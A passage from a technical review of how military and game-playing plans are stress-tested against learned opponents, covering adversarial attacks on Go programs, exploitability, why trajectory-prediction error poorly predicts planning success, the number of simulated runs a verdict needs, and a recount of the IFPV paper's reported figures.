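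One way to keep an opponent plausible is to restrict its search to responses to which the model assigns at least a minimum probability. In the earlier example, a cut-off of 5% excludes z. Plan A's worst success rate is then 80% and B's is 65%, so A ranks higher. A cut-off of 1% includes z, and B ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on whether z's estimated probability is above or below the cut-off, and a model trained on records has the least evidence about rare behaviour.

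It is safer to limit the opponent model to what is physically possible than to what opponents usually do, because a rule against unusual behaviour also excludes an enemy with a new idea. A rule that no aircraft may exceed its top speed excludes only impossible opponents. Testers who want both realism and severity could report the plan's worst result against likely responses and its worst result against all possible ones, and have people examine any failure that only an unlikely response causes.

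### The Go attacks

Research on the board game Go shows what a plausibility filter can miss. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In effect, they searched for a best response to KataGo by training an adversary over thousands of games against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could consult that copy to predict KataGo's replies.

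The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games against a version that chose moves without looking ahead, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. The researchers blocked that trick and looked for another adversary. The next one got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. It won more than 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that looked far enough ahead to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

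Yet this adversary loses to human amateurs. A filter based on how good players behave would probably have rejected it, because its moves look like blunders. But the weakness it exposed was real, and human experts learned its method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer and other researchers then tried to fix the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

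- Adding examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training produced a version that never lost to the original adversary. After further training against this version, the adversary won 92% of games, using 8% as much computing as the defence.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a version that beat most earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games against it at a superhuman setting.
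- Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design, didn't remove the weakness either. The new program also lost to ring attacks.

*Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, notes that with the defences in place, finding new attacks took more computing than attacking the undefended program. But a defence that worked against a known adversary gave little assurance against the next one. AWM's results need the same caution. Its retrained planner did better against attackers that had learned to beat Plan-R1, but a more demanding test would train new attackers against the retrained planner itself.

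KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one in July 2026, as reported by 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin had a two-stone head start, according to 천 (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. An adversary weaker than an amateur had beaten an earlier version of KataGo without a head start, so strength against normal opponents is a poor guide to how a program will do in the worst case.

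### At least, but never at most

Game researchers measure this kind of weakness as *exploitability*. Wang and colleagues define it as how much better a best response does than the *minimax value*, the result when both sides play perfectly. Suppose the game consists only of plans A and B and responses x, y and z. Perfect play is then B against z, where the plan fails 40% of the time and neither side can gain by switching. The best response to A makes it fail 90% of the time, so A's exploitability is 50 percentage points and B's is zero.

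A related measure covers all the players at once. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses

e(π) = (1/|N|) Σᵢ [max over π′ᵢ of uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)],

where N is the set of players, π is their current strategies, uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and π₋ᵢ is what the others are doing. Each bracket is the most that player i could gain by switching alone. When plan A meets response x, the opponent could gain 80 points by moving to z and the planner could gain nothing, so e is 40 points. It is zero only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by switching alone, as with B against z.

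Vidra and colleagues built COA-Bench, a small planning benchmark that reports how unequal the two sides' plan scores are. They call this measure a "Nash gap" but warn that it isn't evidence of equilibrium. The gap rose from .194 to .255 when the opposing side, RED, could choose the best of eight candidate plans instead of taking the first.

RED's "best response" in COA-Bench is also unusual. The benchmark scores each plan separately for effectiveness, cost and risk, then calculates the advantage of the other side, BLUE, as

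(q_blue − q_red + 2) / 4,

where q is a plan's score. RED keeps the candidate with the highest q_red. Given the same candidates, it would make the same choice against every BLUE plan, because q_red doesn't depend on what BLUE does. This selects a good RED plan, but it can't find a weakness specific to a particular BLUE plan.

COA-Bench shows that a verdict can change with the effort put into the search. When RED had 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates, BLUE's advantage was .516, .498, .490, .485 and .479. The advantage was still falling at 16, so the benchmark doesn't show where the decline would stop. In a separate simplified wargame, BLUE's win rate across 50 scenarios fell from 92% to 82% when RED had eight candidates.

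In small games, researchers can calculate the most that any opponent could win from a given player. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does this for simple players in a toy version of poker by computing exact best responses to them. This is impractical in large games because the calculation has to cover the entire tree of possible moves. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a program to approximate the best response, and it learned to exploit an agent modeled on AlphaZero, a strong game-playing design.

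An approximation can only err in one direction. If a search finds opponent β̂, then

F(p, β̂) ≤ max over β of F(p, β),

because the best response is at least as damaging as anything else the opponent could do. Testers do need fresh rollouts to measure F(p, β̂), since the highest of several noisy failure rates is likely to be an overestimate.

Researchers have several ways to bring the estimate closer to the true maximum. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes building three opponents by different methods and keeping the most damaging. MADRID, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compares with the Go attacks, searches for varied situations in which an agent plays badly. It doesn't need to train an opponent. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, checks its learned best responses on a game small enough to solve exactly. Plan testers could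 do the same with a scaled-down scenario. This check makes the search more credible, but the auction study reports only a lower bound for its larger game and leaves a guaranteed upper bound as an open problem.

When a learned opponent wins little, the result is hard to interpret. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, a learned best response won about 1.0 units per round against an AI player early in its training and about 0.25 against later versions. The player may have become less exploitable, or its remaining weaknesses may have become harder to find.

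Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, show how easily a search can miss the strongest attackers. Their attackers interfere with what a simulated robot perceives instead of playing against it, but the same problem applies to opponents. The training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one robot controller often produced weak ones against another. A controller can therefore look robust only because nobody tuned the attack to it. The researchers trained 2,328 attackers for each controller, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200.

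If a search doesn't cover every response, a plan's worst failure rate may be higher than the search shows. When the search tries only x and y, the worst failure rates are 20% for plan A and 35% for plan B, so the testers choose A. If the search also tried z, they would learn that A can fail 90% of the time.

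## What trajectory-prediction error says about a plan test

Searching for the best response takes a lot of computing and may still miss the worst opponent. As evidence that IFPV's opponent is demanding, Huang and colleagues report how accurately its world model predicts where units will move, which takes less computing to measure. They argue that the opponent's ability to put a plan under pressure depends on that accuracy. The accuracy figures look excellent, but when the researchers ran their models as opponents, one with a low prediction error was hardly any harder on plans, on average, than an opponent with no world model.

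### Two measures of distance

Researchers who predict trajectories usually report the same two numbers. For one moving object, let x(t) be its actual position at step t, x̂(t) its predicted position, and T the last step of the prediction. Then

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖x̂(t) − x(t)‖,

FDE = ‖x̂(T) − x(T)‖.

ADE, the average displacement error, is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions. FDE, the final displacement error, is the distance at the last step. If a prediction is off by 1, 2 and 3 metres at three successive steps, its ADE is 2 metres and its FDE is 3. Researchers average these figures over all objects and test cases.

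Many predictors output several possible futures. Researchers often score these with minADE and minFDE, which count only the closest of K predictions, with K typically set to six. A predictor can therefore score well by including the right future at a low probability, which is little help to an opponent that acts only on the most probable prediction.

The actual positions come from recordings, which in driving research are usually logs of real traffic. IFPV's recordings come from its own simulator, ACTS. This is an open-loop test, so a low error shows that the model can reproduce movements recorded in ACTS, including the defenders' movements under whatever controlled them during data collection.

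The same formula means something different in closed loop. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, a 2026 paper on training simulated drivers, uses ADE to compare a simulated driver's path with that of the human who drove the same scene. It treats the result as a measure of how similarly the two behave rather than accuracy. By that measure, an opponent that found a better defence than the recorded one would score worse.

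### What an average can hide

Suppose an engagement has ten units. Predictor A is off by 0.2 on every unit, and predictor B is exactly right about nine and off by 2.0 on the tenth, so both have an average error of 0.2. If the tenth unit is the bomber that decides the outcome, and the defenders must predict its position to within 1.0 to intercept it, A is good enough and B is not. If the tenth unit is a fighter far from the action, B is the better predictor.

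The direction of an error matters too. In *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) compared two predictions about an oncoming vehicle. Both had an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15, but in one the vehicle veered into a driverless car's path, and in the other it steered away. The sensitivity of the car's planning costs to the prediction was 0.90 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

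They then used these sensitivities to weight the ordinary error:

planning-informed error = (1/|A|) Σₐ f(a) · error(a),

where A is the set of other vehicles and f(a) is the weight for vehicle a. In this example, f(a) = 1 + max(0, g − g_true), where g is the sensitivity for the prediction and g_true, here 0.57, is the sensitivity for what really happened. The dangerous prediction gets a weight of 1.33 and the harmless one a weight of 1, so their planning-informed ADEs are about 0.100 and 0.075. IFPV's EVA-Loss is cruder, because it weights a unit by its type, whatever that unit is doing at the time.

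Averaging prediction error unit by unit also ignores whether the predictions fit together. If two aircraft always turn the same way, a model that gives each an even chance of going left or right is correct about each aircraft separately, but it may prepare the defenders for a pair that splits up. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) isolates a related problem in driving by keeping the forecast for each road user fixed and removing only the learned pairing between the driverless car's possible futures and those of the traffic.

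Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how much it can matter which part of a prediction is wrong. In their test, an agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six are relevant to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are irrelevant, such as the position of a wandering distractor. They added noise to selected numbers in a perfect model's predictions.

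Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. With one model, whose noise affected only irrelevant numbers, the planner reached the goal in 97% of attempts. With the other, whose noise mostly affected relevant numbers, it did so in 37%. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was only −0.25 for total error, but −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven models that had learned from data, so the −0.84 comes mainly from the 48 models with artificial noise.

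The experiment also showed that small errors can be harmless. The planner rounds positions to the nearest square, so noise well below half a square made no difference, even on the numbers that mattered, and reducing error further has no benefit.

### IFPV's prediction figures

Huang and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with seven general-purpose language models on the same test set:

| Model | ADE | FDE |
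|---|---|---|
| IFPV's world model | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 0.95 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 3.55 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 3.53 | 3.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.05 | 8.46 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 13.71 | 11.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.27 | 29.66 |
| GLM-4-9B | 18.01 | 22.67 |

IFPV's model had an ADE 81% below that of InternLM2.5-7B, the best of the others. But it had trained on records from ACTS and the general-purpose models had not, so their errors may partly reflect trouble with an unfamiliar task and format. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the comparison, had more than six times the ADE of InternLM2.5-7B. Two of the models had a smaller error at the last step than on average, which is odd because forecast errors should grow over time.

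A more useful baseline would be a simple rule, such as the one driving researchers often use, which assumes every vehicle will keep its current speed and heading. Huang and colleagues report no such baseline. If that rule also scored about 0.2 in ACTS, the fine-tuned model would have learned little of value to a defender.

The errors also have no stated units, and neither do the battlefield's dimensions of 260 by 160. If both use the same scale, 0.18 is less than a thousandth of the map's length. It is also unclear how far ahead the model had to predict. An error of 0.18 would be unremarkable when predicting a tenth of a second ahead, which is one step in ACTS, and much more impressive when predicting ten seconds ahead.

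In a second experiment, replacing the ordinary training loss with EVA-Loss reduced ADE from 0.3113 to 0.1628 and FDE from 0.6494 to 0.4036. The model trained with EVA-Loss seems to be the same one used in the main comparison, but its errors there were about 11% and 34% higher, with an ADE of 0.18 and an FDE of 0.54. A different test set or training run could explain this, but Huang and colleagues don't mention the discrepancy. It makes little difference to the comparison with general-purpose models, but it leaves the true size of the improvement from EVA-Loss uncertain.

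Huang and colleagues conclude that EVA-Loss helps the model predict the most important units. The published errors don't establish this because they are averages over units of all kinds. Reporting the average displacement error (ADE) separately for bombers would test the conclusion.

### Seven plans against three opponents

*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, proposes testing directly whether prediction helps by running a system that predicts and a matched one that doesn't on the same task, in closed loop, and comparing their success. It concludes that a high score on a benchmark that only scores predictions "certifies generation quality, not task success". IFPV's most informative experiment comes close to the comparison the survey recommends. Huang and colleagues ran seven plans against three opponents: one with no world model, one with a world model trained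 with the ordinary loss, and one with a world model trained with EVA-Loss. The table gives the percentage of rollouts in which each plan succeeded, so a lower figure means a harsher opponent.

| Plan | No world model | Ordinary loss | EVA-Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 90.0 | 53.3 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 80.0 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| 6 | 74.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
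| 7 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Mean | 71.1 | 70.0 | 60.0 |

The model trained with the ordinary loss had an ADE of 0.31, about a third of the best general-purpose model's, but giving it to the opponent lowered the plans' mean success rate by only about one percentage point. Four of the seven plans did better against an opponent with this model than against one without a model, and Plan 1's success rate rose from 62% to 90%. Training with EVA-Loss halved the prediction error, and giving the opponent that model lowered mean success by ten points.

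Huang and colleagues take the second result as a sign that better prediction strengthens the defence, but the first result doesn't fit that reading. If accuracy mattered most, an opponent with a fairly accurate model should have clearly beaten one with no model.

The gain from EVA-Loss is also hard to attribute to better aim. The two learned models' average errors differ by about 0.15, which is less than a thousandth of the map's length if the units are the same. The chance of a hit in ACTS falls gradually with distance, so a difference that small would barely affect most shots. Errors on the bombers may be much larger than the average suggests, or EVA-Loss may have changed something besides accuracy, such as which aircraft the defenders went after.

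Huang and colleagues say the ordinary model "may be misled by decoy entities", while EVA-Loss keeps the opponent's attention on threats such as bombers. This is plausible, because some of IFPV's plans send one aircraft to draw the defenders away from the others. A model that gives every unit equal weight could predict the decoy's path perfectly and still send the defenders after it.

But the explanation is untested. If it is right, the ordinary model's opponent should have fired more often at decoys in Plans 1 and 2, and should regain its advantage over those plans when the decoys are removed. Huang and colleagues report neither a count of shots by target nor a run without decoys. The explanation also doesn't account for Plan 3, where the ordinary model's opponent lowered success the most of the three, from 84% to 50%. Plan 3 may have had no decoys, or the result may be partly due to chance,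 since some of these percentages may come from few rollouts.

The choice of opponent also changed which plan looked best. Plan 1 had the lowest success rate against the opponent with no model, the highest against the ordinary model, and the joint lowest against EVA-Loss. Plan 3 was the best plan against the opponent with no model but the worst against the ordinary model. Someone choosing a plan would pick Plan 3, Plan 1 or Plan 7, depending on the opponent, and couldn't tell from the models' ADEs which choice was right.

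Huang and colleagues' opponent separated the plans least in this experiment, although they call it stricter and more "discriminative". Against EVA-Loss, success rates spanned 20 percentage points and three plans tied at 53.3%. The spread was 22 points against no model and 40 against the ordinary one. A harsher opponent doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell plans apart, though a wide spread isn't useful if it comes from an opponent's odd mistakes.

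The size of the overall effect is also uncertain. In this table, the mean suppression rate rises from 28.9% with no world model to 40.0% with EVA-Loss, a relative increase of 39%. In another of the paper's comparisons, which uses plans from four general-purpose language models at two difficulty levels, it rises from 66.2% to 71.5%, a relative increase of 8%. Huang and colleagues give a headline figure of 31.8% but don't show how they calculated it.

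### Evidence from driving

Driving researchers have studied the gap between predicting well and acting well for longer. In most of their experiments, the predictor helps a planner avoid other road users, whereas in IFPV it helps an opponent stop a plan. The driving results can't show how harsh a learned opponent will be, but they do show what happens when a system acts on forecasts of different accuracy.

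*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes static ADE, computed on a fixed dataset, from dynamic ADE, computed while the predictor helps drive a car through simulated traffic that reacts to it. A cautious forecast makes the car slow down and the other drivers respond, so the predictor faces a future that a bolder forecast would not have produced. In tests of eight predictors with two planners, static ADE did not reliably indicate how well the car drove. With the more sophisticated planner, the car even seemed to drive better with predictors that had larger errors.

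Dynamic ADE was a much better guide. Tran and colleagues attribute 77.0% of the simpler planner's mismatch, and 70.3% of the other's, to this "dynamics gap". By the same method, scoring several possible futures instead of one accounts for 70% of the simpler planner's mismatch, so the effects overlap and the percentages do not add up to a whole.

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) tested predictors on 50 difficult scenes from the nuPlan driving benchmark. MTR-Mini, a version of the predictor MTR with 86% fewer parameters, ranked fifth in open loop, with a minADE of 0.64 metres compared with 0.50 for the leader. In closed loop, with a planner that prepares for several possible futures, it had the best driving score of any learned predictor, 0.850 out of 1, compared with 0.818 for the full-size MTR.

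The other traffic in these scenes followed its recorded paths and didn't react to the car. There were also only fifty scenes, so one extra collision raises the collision rate by two percentage points. The result is weak evidence that the smaller predictor is better, but it suggests that small reductions in open-loop error don't reliably improve driving.

Large prediction errors did lower the score. Simple predictors based on speed and heading had minADEs of 2 to 4 metres on the same open-loop test, and with that planner they scored 0.748, the lowest result. Performance held up until the error in simulation reached about 1.3 metres. This resembles the threshold in the grid experiment, where further accuracy stopped mattering once predictions were good enough for the decision.

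Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, looked at 9,059 scenes and found that a lower ADE went with slightly worse driving for all three of their predictors, with correlations of about 0.34 to 0.40 in the wrong direction. A possible reason is that some scenes are easy to predict but hard to drive through, such as a crowded junction where most cars are barely moving. The researchers proposed a score that rewards accuracy in simple scenes and a wide range of predicted futures in dangerous ones:

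score = P_c · diversity − (1 − P_c) · error,

where P_c is the estimated probability that the scene is critical. This score did correlate with driving performance in the right direction, but only at 0.18 to 0.27.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the errors of planners' own paths. Across published results for seven driving systems, displacement error and closed-loop score had a rank correlation of −0.36. Larger errors went with lower scores, as expected, but with seven systems a correlation of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The system with the smallest error had the second-worst closed-loop score. An open-loop score based on collisions, staying on the road and making progress tracked closed-loop scores far better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. The choice of open-loop metric seems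 to matter at least as much as the fact that the test is open-loop.

The same paper cites a Waymo finding that qualifies the more negative results. When Waymo's researchers scaled up the data and computing for one type of model, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way, but this relationship did not hold across different types of model. Prediction error may therefore help a developer compare versions of one opponent, even if it can't rank opponents of different designs.

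Recorded traffic can also make a sharp cut-in look safe, because the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded path instead of braking or swerving. Yadav and Meisen (2026) note in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that a driving system can learn to wait for a gap that is certain to appear in the recording. When they trained their system among simulated vehicles that react, collisions at busy junctions fell by up to 79.5% compared with ordinary training.

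The final tests, though, used recorded traffic again, because with reactive vehicles the score would also depend on how well the traffic model worked. That is sensible for comparing driving systems, but a plan test can't use recorded opponents because its purpose is to see how opponents react to the plan.

### World models that predict well and plan badly

Recent work on simulated robots and navigation shows the same gap between prediction error and task success outside traffic. In *DDP-WM* (2026), a world model helped a robot push a block into place. Removing the part of the model that predicts the background raised its five-step prediction error from 361 wrong pixels to 427 and cut the robot's success rate from 98% to 70%. The reduced model still predicted more accurately than an older model, which got 524 pixels wrong.

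One-step accuracy can be especially misleading. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on a navigation task. One-step error was a good guide when the goal was near, but for more distant goals the two most accurate versions planned worse than a program choosing actions at random. The versions also differed in how much history they used, so accuracy may not have been the cause, but choosing by one-step error would still have meant picking the worst of the three.

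*How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect by varying a scaling factor inside the model. In one version of a target-reaching task, halving the factor increased the five-step prediction error but also improved the success rate. Reducing it to zero worsened both prediction and success in all nine settings. Model versions with about the same error still had different success rates, and which version did better varied by task.

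### What low error supports, and what it leaves out

A low ADE is good evidence that a model has learned how units usually move in engagements like those in its test set. It also rules out the large errors that harmed planning in these experiments. A tester can reasonably reject an opponent whose model can't predict ordinary movements, but a low ADE isn't enough to show that an opponent will test a plan severely.

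A low ADE is only weak evidence that the model will accurately predict reactions to unfamiliar plans. Wang, Fan and Huang cite an earlier analysis of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. The model was accurate on the kinds of games it had trained on but much less accurate for unfamiliar ways of playing. Plan testers can check for this with little extra work by recording the opponent's predictions during the stress test and comparing them with what the units then do. The resulting error is the dynamic ADE of Tran and colleagues. In Bouzidi and colleagues' experiments, MTR-Mini's error rose from 0.64 metres on the standard test to 0.98 metres during the simulated drives, partly because those scenes were harder.

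ADE also doesn't measure whether the opponent chooses a good counteraction. Bouzidi and colleagues included an "oracle" that supplied the other vehicles' exact future paths. Even with the oracle, a planner that considered only one future collided in 12% of scenes and scored 0.746. The more careful planner scored 0.748 with the crudest forecasts. Similarly, a defender could know exactly where a bomber is going and still send the wrong unit to meet it.

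Errors in predicting rare events barely affect an average, even when those events decide the outcome. A full-length ACTS rollout with ten units has 200 steps, and therefore 2,000 positions to predict, so an error of 20 in one position at a critical moment adds only 0.01 to the ADE. In the grid experiment, one model was trained on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. The model predicted most things well but never learned that the agent was carrying the key after picking it up. The planner therefore treated the door as permanently closed and never reached the goal, although the model's total error was similar to that of models that succeeded 97% of the time.

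Wang, Fan and Huang tried two ways of focusing their models on what mattered, and both reduced prediction error. Giving extra weight to the relevant numbers cut success from 75% to 35%, while giving extra weight to key events, such as picking up the key or opening the door, raised it to 79%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. EVA-Loss resembles the first approach because it weights units rather than events, though it seems to have made the opponent in IFPV stronger. Huang and colleagues could test the second approach by giving extra weight to the moments when a bomber turns or fires, then running the new opponent against the same seven plans.

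## How many simulated runs a verdict needs

A rerun of the seven plans would also need many more runs per plan. The published success rates in that comparison are consistent with 10 runs per plan against the opponent with the ordinary model and 15 against the one trained with EVA-Loss, so a single run could move a plan's score by 7 to 10 percentage points. Because hits in ACTS are random, a mediocre plan can easily look excellent in so few runs.

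### From a count to a range

Suppose a plan has the same probability p of failing in every rollout, and no rollout affects another. The number of failures K in n rollouts then follows the *binomial distribution*:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n rollouts fail. If the true failure rate is 40%, ten rollouts will produce six or more failures about one time in six. The typical distance between the observed share of failures and p is the *standard error*, √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is about 15 points for 10 rollouts and just under 6 for 75. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

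A *95% confidence interval* turns the observed share, p̂, into a range for p. The method is right about 95% of the time, in the sense that if many testers used it, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true rate. The simplest version is p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, with p̂ in place of p. It breaks down when no rollout fails, because it then gives a range of zero width, as if the plan could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this:

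[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robotics paper, runs ten trials per result and lists every interval this formula can give for that number. Eight successes are consistent with a true success rate from 49% to 94%. Another robotics paper, *RoboLab* (2026), recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about a single task. With 100 runs, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way.

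When there are no failures at all, a shortcut gives the upper limit. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications, and gave it for samples above 30.

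| Runs, all successful | Failure rate may still be | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 15 | 18% | 20% |
| 75 | 3.9% | 4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Comparing two plans takes more runs than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each plan needs roughly

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

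runs. For success rates of 60% and 70% this comes to about 353, close to the 356 given in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. At the other end, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which ran each robot configuration 40 times, warns that its data cannot resolve differences below about 25 points.

Testers can save runs by giving both plans the same starting conditions and random seeds, then counting only the cases where one plan succeeds and the other fails. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that 57 matched pairs can distinguish success rates 20 points apart, fewer than independent runs would need. Stopping early also saves runs, but it requires a test designed for it, because someone who keeps checking and stops as soon as one plan is ahead will often pick a winner that was ahead only by luck.

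### Recounting IFPV's comparison of opponents

Huang and colleagues' evidence that their learned opponent is harsher comes mainly from a table that tests plans from four language models against three opponents: the rule-based No_Brain, the learned opponent, and a defence controlled by the general-purpose model GLM-5. The paper's appendix lists 100 repetitions, but the table contains figures such as 58.67% and 1.33%, and 100 runs could only produce whole percentages.

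Huang and colleagues do not report counts, so all the counts below are inferred from the percentages. A success rate of 1.33% is one success in 75 runs. All the success rates for No_Brain and the learned opponent fit 75 runs, as do the average losses, hits and shots in the same rows. The figures for the GLM-5 opponent fit between 3 and 15 runs. For example, averages of 0.25 aircraft lost and 6.92 hits fit 12 runs.

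| Plans from | Difficulty | Successes against No_Brain | Against the learned opponent | Against GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | easy | 5 of 75 | 3 of 75 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | difficult | 3 of 75 | 1 of 75 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | easy | 44 of 75 | 36 of 75 | 12 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | difficult | 41 of 75 | 38 of 75 | 11 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | easy | 40 of 75 | 33 of 75 | 8 of 15 |
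| DeepSeek-V3 | difficult | 49 of 75 | 40 of 75 | 6 of 6 |
| GLM-5 | easy | 21 of 75 | 20 of 75 | not tested |
| GLM-5 | difficult | 0 of 75 | 0 of 75 | not tested |

In total, the plans succeeded in 203 of 600 runs against No_Brain and 171 of 600 against the learned opponent, a gap of 5.3 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 10.6. None of the eight rows shows a significant difference by itself. Even the largest gap, 12 points for DeepSeek-V3's plans in the difficult version, has an interval of about −4 to 28.

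Even so, the learned opponent did better in seven of the eight rows and tied in the other, where no plan succeeded against either opponent. It is probably somewhat harder for these plans to beat, but the data can't show whether its advantage is trivial or useful. By the formula above, reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about 1,200 runs against each opponent. If each row actually had 150 runs, which also fits the percentages, the intervals would be about 30% narrower.

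Detecting a large difference takes far fewer runs. Plans from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 37 of 48 runs against GLM-5 and in 147 of 300 against the learned opponent, a difference much too large to attribute to chance. But the reported 100% success rate for DeepSeek-V3's plans against GLM-5 seems to come from six runs, which would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 39%.

The lead of IFPV's own planner, MPHA, is also less certain than it looks. Its success rates of 62% and 60% can't both come from 75 runs, but they could come from 50 or 100. Its 11.7-point lead over Gemini's plans has an interval of about −1 to 24 points with 50 runs at each difficulty level, and about 1 to 22 points with 100.

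### The 31.8% claim

The recount is also relevant to the paper's headline figure for the learned opponent, a 31.8% increase in average suppression. The relative increase in this table is 8%, or about 12% if it is calculated for each row and then averaged. Only one row, DeepSeek-V3's plans in the difficult version, has an increase above 31.8%.

Huang and colleagues give no calculation for the figure, and the appendix's conflicting definition of suppression doesn't explain it. The main text defines suppression as one minus the success rate, while the appendix defines it as hits divided by shots fired. Average suppression under the appendix's definition falls from about 17.5% with No_Brain to 15.8% with the learned opponent, which fired many more shots but hit with a smaller share of them.

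### Many runs of one scenario

More rollouts would narrow these intervals, but only for the one situation being simulated. All of IFPV's runs start from one template, and the learned opponent always takes its most probable action, so repeated runs of a plan differ only in the random hit results and their consequences. If the plan depends on a patrol starting in a particular place, the patrol will start there every time.

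Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose testers draw M scenarios at random from those that matter and run each one N times. The variance of the average success rate is

Var = τ²/M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(NM),

where ρ is the true success rate in a scenario, τ² is how much ρ varies between scenarios, and E is the average over scenarios. Extra runs of the same scenarios shrink the right-hand term but leave τ²/M unchanged.

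In one example, an AI agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, and the tasks vary widely in difficulty. Treating the 400 attempts as independent evidence gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 7.3. Even unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would only reduce the standard error to about 6.5.

The effect on a plan test can be larger. Suppose a plan succeeds 60% of the time on average, but its success rate varies between plausible starting situations with a standard deviation of 20 points. Estimating the overall rate from 75 runs of one situation gives a standard error of about 21 points. Running 75 different situations once each reduces the standard error to under 6 points.

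With a single template, testers can't estimate τ. They could vary whatever the planners are unsure of, such as the defenders' positions or an aircraft's takeoff time. A plan need not work in every situation, but it should still work if the information behind it contains likely errors.

### Searching for failures

IFPV's plans fail so often that ordinary repetition finds failures easily. For a plan that fails once in 10,000 runs, testers may prefer to search. *Adaptive stress testing* trains a program to steer the simulator towards failure, while favouring failures that are likely to occur. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. For each encounter between two aircraft, the search works as follows:

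1. The program chooses a random seed, which fixes the chance events in the next step, such as how a pilot turns.
2. The simulator advances one step and reports how likely those events were, how close the aircraft came, and whether they nearly collided.
3. When the run ends, the program adds up its rewards. It uses the total to decide which sequences of seeds to explore further.
4. After 2,000 such runs, it returns the best sequence, which engineers can replay exactly.

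The reward for state s and chance event x is

R(s, x) = R_E if the run ends in failure; −d if it ends without one; log p(x | s) at every earlier step.

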